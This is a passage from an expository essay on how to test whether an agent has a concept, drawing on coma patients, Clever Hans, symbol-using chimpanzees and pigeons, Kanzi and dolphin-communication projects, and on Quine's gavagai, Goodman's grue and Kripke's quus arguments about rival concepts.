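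The table also shows why it matters to correct for chance. The examination and the imaging agree for 224 of the 353 patients (181 negative and 43 positive on both), or 63%. But most patients were negative on each, so two unrelated tests with the same pass rates would agree 58% of the time. The chance-corrected score, called kappa in this use, is (0.63 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or about 0.14 from the unrounded figures. Bodien and colleagues found values between 0.09 and 0.15 when they compared the examination with fMRI and with EEG separately, and only 0.02 to 0.04 between fMRI and EEG. Two tests of the same ability should agree much better. These tests might measure somewhat different abilities, or patients might drift in and out of awareness between tests.

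If each test had a false-pass rate of 5% and every patient had taken each available test once, we would expect luck to produce about 16 passes from the 241 patients, 79 of whom had both fMRI and EEG. The top row has 60, far more than that. But Bodien and colleagues counted the best performance from each method, and they couldn't determine how many poorer ones this excluded. A patient who was guessing would have a 26% chance of passing at least once in six independent attempts at 5% each. The centres' strict criteria make such a high error rate unlikely, though the proportion of patients who passed ranged from 2% at one centre to 45% at another, and the centres used different tasks and analyses.

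Other evidence is harder to explain by luck. The patients who passed were younger on average, and 65% of them had injuries from physical trauma, compared with 38% of those who failed. Lucky passes would not depend on age or type of injury, unless younger patients had taken more tests. Earlier studies that Bodien and colleagues cite also found that patients who passed recovered faster and were doing better a year after the injury, which lucky passes could not predict.

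The number of patients who understand may be much higher than 60. If unresponsive patients who understand pass only 38% of the time, as the responsive ones did, and there were no false passes, then 60 passes would imply that about 156 of the 241 unresponsive patients understood. This is not a literal count, because patients who can respond at the bedside may differ in many ways from those who cannot. The sample also wasn't random, since it included many people who had survived long enough to reach a specialised research centre.

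A later paper, *Can she hear me?*, still gives a figure of up to one in four for patients who seem entirely unaware at the bedside. But in Bodien and colleagues' data, that quarter also includes patients who showed some other sign of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes. Among the 140 patients in a coma or vegetative state, 28 (one in five) passed.

For an individual patient, a pass is much stronger evidence than a failure. Suppose that 38% of patients who understand pass the test, that 5% of those who don't understand also pass, and that a particular patient seemed 50% likely to understand before the test. A pass would raise that probability to 88%. A failure would lower it only to 39%, so doctors would have little reason to treat the patient as unable to understand them.

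## Ruling out cues and trained routines

An agent is very unlikely to score 20 out of 20 by guessing, but it could do so without having the concept "same". It might pick up cues from someone who knows the answer, or it might have been trained what to do in each situation in the test. To rule out these explanations, the tester has to change the test so that the cues disappear or the training no longer applies.

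### A horse that read its questioners

In the early 1900s a retired Berlin schoolteacher, Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited a horse called Hans that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with a hoof. In 1904 a commission that included the psychologist Carl Stumpf looked for tricks and found none. Hans often answered correctly when von Osten was away and a stranger asked the questions, which seemed to rule out a secret signal.

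Stumpf's student Oskar Pfungst then compared how Hans did when the questioner knew the answer and when the questioner did not. When Hans was shown a number on a card, he tapped the right number 98% of the time if the questioner had seen the card and 8% of the time if not. In another test, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered a second, so that only Hans had heard both. Hans gave the correct sum in 3 of 31 trials, compared with 29 of 31 when the questioner knew both numbers.

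Hans was evidently getting the answers from the questioner, but Pfungst still had to find out how. He fitted the horse with large blinders. Hans was right 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% when he couldn't. Pfungst then noticed that people leaned forward slightly after asking a question, to watch the hoof, and raised their heads a tiny amount when the taps reached the number they expected. Hans started tapping at the first movement and stopped at the second. Pfungst could start and stop him with these movements alone, without asking anything. He also took the horse's part, tapping with his hand while 25 people each thought of a number. All but two of them made the telltale movement, most without knowing it.

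The commission had looked for fraud, but nobody was cheating. Hans was relying on an impressive skill at watching people, not guessing.

The remedy is a blind test, in which nobody the agent can perceive knows the right answer. At the wall, a helper could arrange the objects at random behind a screen and leave, so that the tester who then removes the screen and sounds the tone would have no answer to give away. A person who doesn't know the answer should also record the agent's choice, since a hopeful scorer may count an ambiguous nudge as a success. Who decides that the agent has finished also matters. Hans's questioners in effect ended each answer for him, and a tester who waits until the agent's hand is on the right object would do the same.

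Blind testing doesn't remove cues from the objects themselves. If the helper always picks up the matching object last, that object may be slightly warmer than the other one. The helper can prevent this by handling both objects equally.

### Two chimpanzees and six tools

Another way to prevent cues from people is to have two animals communicate with each other. Savage-Rumbaugh, Rumbaugh and Boysen (1978), in *Linguistically mediated tool use and exchange by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, taught two chimpanzees, Sherman and Austin, to ask each other for tools by pressing symbols on a keyboard. One chimpanzee needed a particular tool to get food, and the other had the tools. The first pressed the symbol for the tool it needed, and the second picked that tool from six and handed it over. They then shared the food.

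The two chimpanzees succeeded 92% of the time, even with no experimenter in the room, and they readily swapped roles. When the researchers switched off the keyboards, the chimpanzees could still see and hear each other and gesture freely, but their success rate dropped to 10%, compared with the 17% expected from picking one of six tools at random. They had therefore been using the symbols to tell each other which tool was needed.

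This experiment includes both parts of the test, a signal and an action that matches it, and controls well for luck and for cues from people. Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues concluded that the chimpanzees understood that their symbols stood for things and could be used to communicate.

Bennett called the experiment elegant and liked that the animals faced the problem "How can it be opened?" rather than "What does the experimenter want me to do?" But he thought the conclusion was wrong, and asked what distinguishes communicating from simply getting something done. If pressing a symbol counts as communication because it purposefully brings about a desired result, then every purposeful act is a request to the universe. We could require a sentient recipient, but we would then have to explain what difference the recipient makes.

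Bennett answered that a communicator tries to change what someone else believes. A chimpanzee that asks for a wrench in this sense wants its partner to believe that it wants the wrench, which requires a belief about a belief about a desire. In his view, the experiment gave no evidence that chimpanzees have such beliefs. He also could not find a meaning of "symbolic" that made the conclusion both true and new. The chimpanzees knew that certain symbols went with certain tools and that this was useful, but earlier work had already shown that chimpanzees could learn such things.

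A standard like this can become impossible for an animal to meet. In *Interaction and Ostension*, Sievers (2022) criticises researchers who require an even longer chain of thoughts, in which the speaker wants the hearer to know that the speaker wants the hearer to know something. If apes cannot have such thoughts, nothing they do will count as evidence under this definition. Philosophers developed these definitions from human examples, such as showing a man a photograph of his wife being overfamiliar with someone else, and Sievers doubts that they suit comparisons between species.

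A tester who wants to know whether a chimpanzee has the concept "wrench" mainly needs to find out whether its exchange with a partner required any concept at all. The tester can leave open what the chimpanzee thinks its partner believes.

### Two pigeons and three colours

Epstein, Lanza and Skinner (1980), in *Symbolic Communication Between Two Pigeons (Columba livia domestica)*, got a very similar exchange out of two pigeons called Jack and Jill. Their model was a different experiment with chimpanzees by Savage-Rumbaugh's group, in which one animal saw an experimenter hide some food and named it by symbol, and the other then asked for it by symbol. The pigeons stood on either side of a clear partition, each with its own set of keys. Behind a curtain on Jill's side was a red, green or yellow light that Jack could not see. Each exchange went as follows:

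1. Jack pecked a key labelled "What color?"
2. Jill pushed its head through the curtain and looked at the light.
3. Jill pecked the key marked R, G or Y, which lit up.
4. Jack pecked a key labelled "Thank you", which gave Jill some grain.
5. Jack pecked a red, green or yellow key, and got grain if the colour was right.

The researchers trained each bird separately for five weeks. Jill learned to peck the right letter while the light was in plain view. The researchers then gradually moved the light back into a recess and covered the opening with a curtain. Jack first learned which colour to peck for each letter, then to ask for a letter, and finally to reward Jill before choosing a colour. The first time the birds worked together, they were right on more than half of the trials. If both had pecked at random, they would have been right on 11%, because each bird had a one in three chance of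 pecking correctly. After living together in the chamber for five days, they were right on more than 90%.

The controls for the pigeons were about as good as those for the chimpanzees. Electrical equipment ran the sessions, so there was no experimenter to give the birds cues. When the researchers covered Jill's letters, Jack chose the right colour on 30% of 135 trials, about the rate expected from guessing among three colours. The pigeons' task was harder in one respect, because Jack had to match a letter to a colour, while the second chimpanzee in the food experiment could have succeeded by copying the symbol its partner had just used.

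Epstein and colleagues described this as a "sustained and natural conversation", but explained it differently at the end of their report. Jack pecked "What color?" because doing so had reliably made a letter light up, and pecking the corresponding colour after "Thank you" had then produced grain. Jill looked behind the curtain and pecked a letter because that had also led to grain. Each step was just the cue for the next. They added that a similar account would fit the chimpanzees and comparable human language.

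In *On Pigeons and People*, Epstein (1981) explains that he and his colleagues had set out to make this point. The chimpanzee researchers had attributed the performance to intentions, knowledge and the flow of information, but he thought a history of the animals' training would have described what happened more clearly. He gives an example of how tempting it can be to attribute intentions. Just before Jack pecked "Thank you", Jill would peck rapidly at the partition in his direction. The manuscript described Jill as "trying to hasten Jack's performance", but an editor at *Science* cut the phrase. Epstein preferred the simpler explanation that Jill pecked towards Jack's movements because, at that moment, they regularly came before food.

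In *"Lying" in the pigeon*, Lanza, Starr and Skinner (1982) gave two pigeons larger rewards for reporting red than for reporting yellow or green, and both went through a period of reporting other colours as red. On Bennett's view of communication, a liar tries to make someone believe something false, but the larger reward explains the pigeons' behaviour without any such intention. The experiment also shows how a test could miss a concept, because a bird that can tell yellow from red may still report yellow as red if that brings a larger reward.

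### How much the pigeons refute

The pigeons Jack and Jill pose the most serious challenge to using communication and matching action as tests for concepts. They sent the right signals and took the right actions, and the controls ruled out luck and cues from people. But three memorised pairs for each bird and a fixed order of pecks could have produced everything they did. The experiment therefore shows that we can't infer an understanding of the symbols from a reliable exchange of this kind, whether it is between pigeons, chimpanzees or machines.

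The pigeon experiment doesn't show that Sherman and Austin were following a routine. A child who has memorised the times tables gives the same answers up to 12 × 12 as a child who can multiply, but that doesn't prove that the second child can't multiply. The experiments also differed in ways that might matter. The pigeons had three colours, while Sherman and Austin had 11 foods. The pigeons' letters were always in the same places, so Jack could have been responding to the position of the lit key and ignoring the letter. At that stage, neither bird had done the other's job.

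If an explanation in terms of rewards also fits human conversation, as Epstein and colleagues claimed, then finding that it fits an animal's behaviour cannot show that the animal lacks concepts, because people have concepts.

The experiment also doesn't show that pigeons lack the concept "red". On the weakest of the three standards, sorting cases correctly, a pigeon would have the concept if it could pick out shades of red it had never seen before. The equivalent test for the two children would be to ask them for 13 × 17. Jack and Jill only saw the same three colours throughout, so we can't tell from their results whether they would pass.

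### Trying something the training did not cover

A transfer test does the same for an agent by using cases unlike those in its training. Only the first response to each new case counts. Suppose the tester shows the agent ten new pairs of objects, ten times each, and rewards every correct answer. An agent that guesses the first time it sees each pair and remembers the result will get about five of the ten first presentations right and all 90 of the later ones. It will score about 95% overall but only about 50% on first presentations. Testing without rewards or corrections prevents this kind of learning. The problem is familiar from AI systems, whose training data may include the test questions.

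New cases are harder to devise for names than for a concept like "same", because Jill could not have known which letter the researchers had chosen for blue, however well it understood the letters. So the tester has to find a new use for names the agent already knows.

Savage-Rumbaugh's group did this in 1980 with Sherman, Austin and a third chimpanzee, Lana. All three learned to label three foods with a symbol for "food" and three tools with a symbol for "tool". The researchers then showed them the symbols for other foods and tools, without the objects. Sherman and Austin put nearly all of these symbols into the right category on the first trial, but Lana failed. Her earlier training had mostly taught her to pair symbols with objects.

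The symbol-sorting test answers the pigeon experiment better than any argument about the word "communication". To classify the symbol for a banana as "food", a chimpanzee has to connect the symbol to some fact about bananas, and nobody had ever rewarded Sherman or Austin for that answer. Lana's failure shows that knowing which symbol goes with which object is not enough to pass. However, a sceptic could reply that food symbols had usually led to eating, and that Sherman and Austin were sorting the symbols by whether each one made them expect a meal. A test with several categories unrelated to food would be more convincing.

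Ristau (1983), commenting on later work with the chimpanzees in *Symbols and indication in apes and other species?*, asked for tests outside the routine, in which the animals could use their symbols spontaneously and in new ways. She was also concerned about the difference between naming a thing and requesting it. *Why talk?*, another comment on the same work, argues that apes and children differ profoundly in why they use language. That is a good reason not to call the chimpanzees' skill human language, but it is a weaker objection to crediting them with a concept, because an ape could know what a wrench is without being interested in discussing it.

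The tester can also go beyond the training by combining familiar signals in new ways, such as "not same shape" at the wall. A routine that stored one response for each whole instruction would have no response to a new combination. The tester should check that responding to only one word would not give the right answer.

Exchanging roles can also help rule out trained routines, provided the agent has not been trained separately in the second role. Sherman and Austin's exchange would be much weaker evidence if each had already practised both asking for tools and handing them over with a human partner. Epstein describes how he and Skinner later trained Jack and Jill in each other's roles. Both birds succeeded, but this shows only that pigeons can learn two routines.

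The next result is harder to dismiss. The researchers removed the partition and put each bird in the chamber alone, with both sets of keys. Within about 20 minutes, without further training, the bird was looking at the hidden colour, pecking the matching letter, walking to the other side, looking back at the lit letter and then choosing the colour. It didn't have to peck the letter to get food, so it seemed to be leaving itself a note. The birds stopped pecking letters when the researchers took the curtain away and left the colour in plain view, and started again when the researchers put the curtain back or made them wait before choosing.

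Epstein interpreted this as two trained repertoires merging spontaneously. But the birds were using old signals for a new purpose, and only when it helped, which is much of what Ristau had wanted to see in apes. Either pigeons understand a little more than the original experiment suggested, or combined habits can produce much of what looks like understanding. The behaviour fits both explanations, and telling them apart would have required tests with new objects or colours.

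### What an agent does when its signal fails

A fixed routine depends on each step leading to the next, so a tester can check for one by making a step fail. Sievers describes evidence that several species signal with a goal. They signal when an audience is present, persist or elaborate if nothing happens, and stop once they have what they wanted. In one set of observations, when a bonobo stopped playing or grooming with a partner, the partner used gestures, calls, looks and changes of posture to get it to start again. Sievers argues that researchers should study such exchanges over several turns, because animals may use trial and error to establish what they mean.

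Persistence alone is weak evidence. Jack and Jill would peck hard at the partition if the other bird was slow, and hungry animals often become more active and vary their behaviour more when an expected reward fails to arrive. An agent that tried everything it knew would eventually hit on a better signal. The tester should therefore look for a change that fits the mistake. If the agent asks for the red cube and gets a red ball, it should refuse the ball and signal something about shape. If it gets a blue cube, it should signal something about colour. A routine might include a general response to failure, but to pass it would need a separate response for each kind of failure, and the tester can keep inventing new kinds.

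### Kanzi and 660 requests

The best-known test of an animal on new combinations involved Kanzi, a bonobo who had picked up symbols while researchers were trying to teach them to his adoptive mother. He also seemed to understand a lot of spoken English. In a 1993 study, Savage-Rumbaugh and her colleagues gave Kanzi and a two-year-old girl, Alia, the same 660 spoken requests, such as to put one object in another or to fetch something from a different room. The requests were new to both, and many were odd enough that neither was likely to have seen anyone carry them out.

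In the later, blind trials, the experimenter spoke from behind a one-way mirror, and the other people in the room wore headphones playing music so that they couldn't hear the request and give away the answer. Kanzi was right on 74% of these trials and Alia on 65%. The test has no simple chance level, but an agent that picked an action and one or two objects at random would rarely be right.

One dispute was over whether the researchers should have counted responses as correct when they came only after a hesitation, or after the experimenter had repeated or reworded the request. Allowing this is reasonable with a small child or an ape, who may be distracted, but each extra attempt also gives the listener another chance. The same rules applied to Alia, so comparing her score with the ape's is more informative than either percentage alone.

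A more serious problem is that Kanzi could have carried out many of the requests without understanding the grammar. Someone who knows the words "ball" and "refrigerator" will probably put the ball in the refrigerator, because the reverse is impossible. The best tests were therefore pairs of requests that used the same words in a different order, such as "pour the Coke in the lemonade" and "pour the lemonade in the Coke". A listener who understood only the words should get about half of these right, and Kanzi got about three-quarters.

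In 2017 the linguist Robert Truswell found in these results that Kanzi was right only 22% of the time, compared with 68% for Alia, when a request named two things joined by "and" and both had to be fetched or shown. Kanzi usually dealt with one and ignored the other. Truswell argued that Kanzi didn't group words into phrases as people do. Savage-Rumbaugh's group had suggested that he had trouble keeping both things in memory, but Truswell thought this unlikely, because Kanzi coped with other requests that were just as long.

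Truswell's result limits what we can say about Kanzi's grammar, but it doesn't mean his performance was a trained routine. Training on particular sentences could not have prepared him for hundreds of new ones, and the experimenters in the blind trials could not have shown him what to do. He could evidently use concepts such as "ball" and "refrigerator" in combinations that were new to him, which is roughly what the second standard for having a concept requires.

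Wrong answers can also be informative. In *Mental representation of symbols as revealed by vocabulary errors in two bonobos*, Lyn (2007) examined the errors in more than ten years of vocabulary tests from two bonobos who used a keyboard of over 200 symbols. The wrong items they chose tended to look or sound like the right one, or to be things they had often encountered with it. Guessing would not produce this pattern. But we would expect the same kinds of errors from an animal that had only learned associations, because neither recognising how a thing looks nor linking it with what usually accompanies it requires much of a concept.

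Researchers still disagree about the ape projects. Lyn and Christopher (2020) argue in *How environment can reveal semantic capacities in nonhuman animals* that animals raised in rich surroundings have shown remarkable use of symbols, and that researchers who study the evolution of language too often ignore these results.

### The Doctor Dolittle challenge

All these animals had to learn signals that people invented. In 2023 Yossi Yovel and Oded Rechavi, biologists at Tel Aviv University, set three conditions that AI would have to meet to let us talk with animals. The AI should use the animal's own signals, without training the animal on ours. It should do so in several contexts, such as courtship and alarm. And the animal should respond measurably, as though it were communicating with a member of its own species.

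Robot bees show how hard this is. Honeybees tell one another where food is by dancing in the hive, and since the late 1980s researchers have built robots that imitate the dance. Some bees follow a robot's dance and fly off in roughly the direction it indicates. This meets the first condition and partly meets the third, but the robots can communicate only the location of food.

In May 2025 a team led by the dolphin researcher Laela Sayigh won the first Coller-Dolittle Prize, an annual award for progress towards two-way communication with animals. Bottlenose dolphins have individual whistles that work rather like names. Sayigh's team found 22 other types of whistle that several dolphins shared, and began playing two of them to wild dolphins while a drone filmed the reactions. Dolphins tended to move away from one, which may be an alarm. They seemed to use the other when something unexpected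 happened.

In April 2025, Google announced DolphinGemma, an AI model trained on recordings of wild dolphins to predict the next sound in a sequence. The researchers who record these dolphins also use an underwater computer that plays invented whistles for objects the dolphins like, such as seaweed or a scarf. They hope a dolphin will copy a whistle to ask for the object, which a diver can then hand over. This is quite similar to what Sherman and Austin did and would need the same controls.

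Later in 2025, a study of zebra finches used the birds' errors to investigate what their calls mean to them. The birds learned to peck a key to skip calls that did not lead to food. They mixed up calls with similar uses more often than similarity in sound would predict, which suggests that they group the calls partly by meaning.

| Work | Animal's own signals? | Several contexts? | Response as to its own species? |
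|---|---|---|---|
| Robot bee | Yes | No, only the location of food | Partly |
| Shared dolphin whistles | Yes | Possibly two | Early signs, from playing single whistles |
| Underwater computer for dolphins | No, invented whistles | No, only requests for objects | No |
| Zebra finch calls | Yes | Yes, most of the birds' calls | No, the birds pecked a key for food |

None of this work meets all three conditions. The work with dolphin whistles comes closest, but playing a whistle and watching the dolphins leave is not yet an exchange. The next step would be to answer a dolphin's behaviour with a second whistle and see whether its response depends on which whistle it hears.

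Meeting all three conditions would still not show that we share a concept with the animal. A machine could learn from thousands of recordings which call usually follows which, and keep a dolphin engaged without anybody knowing what either side's calls meant. Like Jack and Jill, the machine would be following a learned routine, and the dolphin would need a transfer test to find out whether the machine understood the calls.

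## Ruling out a different concept that gives the same answers

An agent can pass blind tests on new objects, with no cues or trained routine to rely on, and still have a different concept from the tester's. In the matching task at the wall, the sample was a red cube and the choices were a red cube and a blue ball. An agent whose tone means "same colour" would move the red cube forward every time, and so would one whose tone means "same shape". Both are genuine concepts that the agents can apply to new objects. They are rival concepts to "same" because they give the same answers as it does on every case tested so far.

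### How many sortings the tests leave open

There are 2^10, or 1,024, ways to sort ten objects into yes and no. Suppose the tester tries six of the objects and the agent gives the expected answer each time. The other four can still go either way, which leaves 2^4, or 16, possible sortings. Each of these four objects is a yes in eight of those sortings and a no in the other eight. The six answers therefore don't help the tester predict the seventh unless the tester has some reason to think that some sortings are more likely than others.

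"Same" applies to pairs of objects, so there are many more alternatives to rule out than for a concept that applies to single objects. Ten objects form 45 pairs, which can be sorted into "same" and "not same" in about 35 trillion ways. A tester who tried all 45 pairs would still know only about those ten objects. An eleventh object would add ten pairs, which could be sorted in 1,024 ways.

Most of these sortings are arbitrary lists that nobody would take seriously as concepts, but three well-known philosophical arguments show how hard it is to say what justifies ignoring them. People often confuse these arguments with one another because each involves a strange alternative that fits all the evidence.

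### Gavagai

Quine imagined a linguist who meets a speaker of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past, the speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit" as a first guess. To check it, the linguist asks "Gavagai?" in various situations and notes whether the speaker agrees. This requires knowing which native words mean yes and no. Quine suggested repeating the speaker's remarks back to him, since the word he usually answers with is probably "yes". The test also requires answers that depend on what the speaker perceives at the time. If the sentence meant that someone was away tracking a giraffe, he might agree to it all day, whatever ran past.

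The *stimulus meaning* of a sentence consists of the sensory stimulations that would prompt a speaker to agree to it and those that would prompt the speaker to disagree. Quine spoke of stimulations and not of rabbits because a convincing fake rabbit would get the same answer. In the account given by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, the argument goes roughly as follows:

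1. The only evidence for what a word refers to is what its speakers would agree and disagree with in various circumstances.
2. Whenever a rabbit is in view, so are an undetached part of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life. "There's a rabbit", "there's an undetached rabbit part" and "there's a rabbit stage" therefore have the same stimulus meaning.
3. So the evidence cannot settle which of these things "gavagai" refers to.
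4. If the physical facts do not settle what a word refers to, nothing does.
5. There is therefore no fact about which of them the word refers to.

The linguist might point to the rabbit's ear and then its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. Quine replied that the linguist would first have to translate "is the same as", and the native phrase might mean "is part of the same rabbit as". A speaker talking about rabbit parts could then truthfully say yes. Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor tried to strengthen this objection to Quine, while Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard argued that Quine could always find another translation to fit, however odd.

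### Grue

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman was concerned with prediction, not translation. His word "grue" applies to green things up to some future time *t* and to blue things after it.

1. Every emerald that anyone has examined was green, and it is not yet *t*.
2. Every one of those emeralds was therefore also grue.
3. So the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well.
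4. After *t*, the first predicts green emeralds and the second predicts blue ones.
5. Past cases alone therefore do not determine which pattern to project into the future.

"Grue" may seem unfair because its definition mentions a time. Goodman answered that this depends on which words we start with. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue until *t* and green afterwards) would have to mention a time to define "green" as grue until *t* and bleen afterwards.

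### Quus

In 1982 the American philosopher Saul Kripke published an argument about following rules, drawn from his reading of Wittgenstein. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Somebody asks you for 68 + 57, and you say 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant "quus", which gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise.

1. Quus agrees with addition on every sum you have ever done, so your past answers do not show which of them you meant.
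2. Your past thoughts do not show it either. If you told yourself to count two heaps together, the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way.
3. Nor do your dispositions. They determine what you would answer, not what you ought to answer, and people are disposed to make mistakes.
4. So no fact about you made "plus" mean addition, and nothing makes 125 the right answer.

Quine allowed the linguist only outward behaviour as evidence, but Kripke's sceptic lets you search your own mind as well. Goodman's problem would arise even for somebody who knew exactly what every word meant. The three arguments suggest different kinds of rival concept at the wall, and a further test helps more with some kinds than with others.

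| Argument | What the tone might mean instead of "same" | What a further test could show |
|---|---|---|
| Gavagai | There is one scattered object on the shelf, made up of two matching parts | Nothing, because the answers would always agree |
| Grue | "Same" until the thousandth trial and "different" after it | Whether the answers change at that trial, but they could still change later |
| Quus | "Same" for objects up to 5 kg and "different" for heavier ones | What the agent does with heavy objects, but not whether a wrong answer is a mistake or a different rule |

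The first kind of rival concept sounds the most baffling but matters least in practice. Williams (2008) explains in *Gavagai again* Quine's point that we can divide the world up differently without much effect on which sentences count as true. An agent that divides it up differently but never disagrees with the tester about any pair will never move the wrong object forward.

### Choosing the test that separates the likeliest rivals

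A tester can't rule out every possible rival concept, but can usually list the likely ones. Suppose the objects vary only in colour, shape and size. The agent might be comparing any one, any two or all three of these features, which gives seven candidate concepts. All seven give the answer "yes" for two identical red cubes and "no" for a small red cube and a large blue ball, so even a thousand trials with such pairs would not rule out any of them.

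Three other pairs are enough to separate them. In each, the objects differ in just one respect.

| What the tone means | Red cube and blue cube | Red cube and red ball | Small and large red cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same colour, shape and size | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Same colour and shape | Silent | Silent | Tone |
| Same colour and size | Silent | Tone | Silent |
| Same shape and size | Tone | Silent | Silent |
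| Same colour | Silent | Tone | Tone |
| Same shape | Tone | Silent | Tone |
| Same size | Tone | Tone | Silent |

No two rows are alike, so the three answers identify the candidate. Three yes-or-no answers can form eight patterns, and the only one missing from the table is a tone every time. Getting that pattern would mean the tester had left something off the list, such as "alike in most respects".

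Agents make mistakes, so one answer of each kind is not enough. If the agent is right 90% of the time, the tester can use five different pairs of each kind, 15 trials in total, and take the majority answer for each kind. The chance that any of the three majorities is wrong is then about 2.5%.

Twenty answers could separate even a million rival concepts if every test split the remaining ones evenly. But if each rival differs from "same" in just one case, different for each rival, each test removes only one, as with the passwords.

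When some rival concepts are more likely than others, the best test is usually the one that splits the probability most evenly. Suppose the tester thinks there is a 50% chance that the tone means "same in all three respects", a 30% chance that it means "same colour", and a 4% chance for each of the other five meanings. The red cube and red ball are then a better first pair than the red cube and blue cube. Silence for the red cube and red ball would raise the 50% to 81%, while silence for the red cube and blue cube would raise it only to 57%, because an agent that compared only colours would also be silent.

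The choice of test pairs also depends on whether the rival concept is broader or narrower than the intended one. "Same colour" is broader than "same", so it gives the right answer on every pair that is the same, and only near misses, such as two objects that match in colour but not in shape, can expose it. A narrower rival, such as "both are small red cubes", would give the right answer on those near misses. To expose it, the tester needs new pairs that match, such as two green cones. People tend to misunderstand a concept in a few familiar ways. Teachers rely on this when they set exams, and the "keystone questions" used in work on language models are based on the same idea.

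All this assumes the tester's list includes the rival concept the agent actually has, so the tester needs some reason to think the concepts left off the list are unlikely.

### Simplicity

"Same" is simpler than "same until the thousandth trial", which is the most obvious reason to prefer it. Minsky's sparseness principle was an argument of this kind. But as Goodman replied in the case of "grue", what counts as simple depends on which concepts one starts with.

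The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of digits, written *K*, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. This length depends on the programming language, but a theorem shows that changing the language alters it by at most a fixed number of bits, however long the string is. That difference matters little for very complex things, but it could easily exceed the few bits that separate "green" from "grue", so an agent with a different starting language could find "grue" simpler.

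An argument from simplicity therefore assumes that the agent builds its concepts from much the same materials as we do. This is reasonable for many animals, though not in every respect. Bees see ultraviolet, so two flowers that look the same to us can look different to them. A language model learned from people's writing, in which "green" is far more common than "grue", but neural networks also pick up simple statistical patterns that people don't notice. For an alien, we would have only general arguments like Minsky's.

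Goodman thought we are right to project "green" because people have often projected it successfully in the past. This helps a tester whose agent has a similar history, but an alien would not have one.

### Defining concepts by what they determine

*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (Hu, 2025) proposes a way to identify natural divisions of experience without using human vocabulary. It treats everything an agent has experienced as one long string of digits, *I*. Two concepts, *A* and *B*, divide *I* properly only if a program can recover any one of the three strings from the other two with almost no extra information. Hu calls this relation a *determination*. Requiring it prevents an agent from inventing concepts unrelated to its experience.

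Many divisions would pass, so Hu ranks them by their *excess information*:

Δ = *K*(*A*) + *K*(*B*) − *K*(*I*)

The excess is the extra length needed to describe the parts separately. Suppose the shortest description of a video of a cat takes 1,000 bits. If the cat alone takes 300 and the background 720, the excess is 20. If we instead cut every frame down the middle, each half might take 600 bits, because both descriptions would have to include the cat's fur. The excess would then be 200, so dividing the video into cat and background is more natural.

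Hu proves that the number of divisions with an excess of at most *L* bits is no more than about 2^*L* times a factor that depends on how complex the experience is. This limits the number of natural rivals and may also explain why a few examples are often enough to teach a concept. If two agents watch the same video and divide it up by the same procedure, one can point out the cat in the first frame and the other can follow it through the rest. Hu shows that a small hint like this can single out only a division with low excess.

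Hu acknowledges that no program can calculate *K* in general, so in practice an agent must use the shortest descriptions it can find. The division with the lowest excess may also be useless, with one concept being the whole of experience and the other empty. To address this, Hu makes concepts compete for each new piece of experience, which goes to whichever concept helps to describe it more briefly, given limited computing power.

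The proposal does not solve Goodman's problem. In any record that ends before *t*, the green things and the grue things are the same things, so both concepts divide the record in the same way and have the same excess. How an agent classifies the first blue emerald after *t* depends on its procedure for extending concepts. Two copies of one AI system would share that procedure, but we could not assume that an alien did. The agents also need similar experiences. Hu points out that a dictionary can translate "horse" between English and Chinese in one line, but introducing the concept to people who have never seen a horse takes a long explanation.

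### Natural properties

The philosopher David Lewis argued that the reason to interpret a word as "green" rather than "grue" lies in the world, not in the mind. He held that some properties are more natural than others, so that pieces of gold are all of a kind in a way that grue things are not. On his view, if two interpretations fit a speaker's behaviour equally well, the correct one assigns the more natural properties to the speaker's words. Philosophers call this *reference magnetism*, because natural properties attract words like magnets.

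According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis was responding to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who had argued that adding conditions to an interpretation never helps, because we have to state the conditions in words, and somebody can reinterpret those words too. Lewis answered that naturalness is a fact about how the world is divided up, whatever anyone says, rather than one more thing we say about the world. However, he took this fact to be basic, so he did not offer a test for which properties are natural.

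This idea may be more useful than the others with an alien, because an alien lives under the same laws of physics as we do. It should help with "gold" or "electron" but much less with "high-risk" or "overpriced", which depend on what someone stands to lose or is willing to pay. Animals do not always divide the world along physical lines either. A bird may group beetles with berries because it eats both. A language model's concepts should follow natural divisions where the concepts of the people who wrote its training text did, but they may not elsewhere.

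### Charity

Quine thought that if a translation makes a speaker seem to believe many silly things, the translation is probably wrong. Davidson developed this *principle of charity* further. What a speaker says depends on both what the words mean and what the speaker believes, so an interpreter can't work out either without assuming something about the other. Davidson's interpreter starts by assuming that the speaker is rational and has mostly intelligible beliefs. If people say "Es regnet" when it is raining, they probably believe that it is raining, and that is probably what the words mean.

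Charity does not always give a single answer. In one of Davidson's examples, someone calls emeralds "blue". We can take her to mean green and be right about emeralds, or to mean blue and be wrong. Davidson thought either interpretation would work as long as we kept to it. Quine described a related problem, in which the local people recognise a half-hidden rabbit by a fly that accompanies rabbits. They would say "Gavagai" on seeing the fly and the linguist would not say "rabbit", but only because they knew about the fly and the linguist did not.

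If the agent behind the wall stays silent when the tester puts down two red cubes, it might have a narrower concept than "same", or it might see a difference that the tester can't. The tester can check the second possibility by measuring the light each cube reflects, including ultraviolet, and then trying two cubes with matching readings.

Charity is risky in a test for intelligence because it assumes part of what the test is meant to establish. A sufficiently charitable tester could explain every wrong answer as a right answer to some other question. The principle seems safest with animals, because we often know their needs from other evidence and can tell what it would be sensible for them to do. An alien might be entirely rational but want things we would never think of. Language models pose a further problem, because Lewis required an interpreter to assume that a speaker asserts only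 what he thinks is very probably true, and a language model can play a character or produce a false statement on request.

### Similar bodies and experiences

Quine pointed out that a linguist who translates a speaker's word as "rabbit" assumes the speaker is enough like us to have a short word for rabbits but not for rabbit stages. People make this assumption about one another all the time, and it works well because we have similar bodies and live in similar places.

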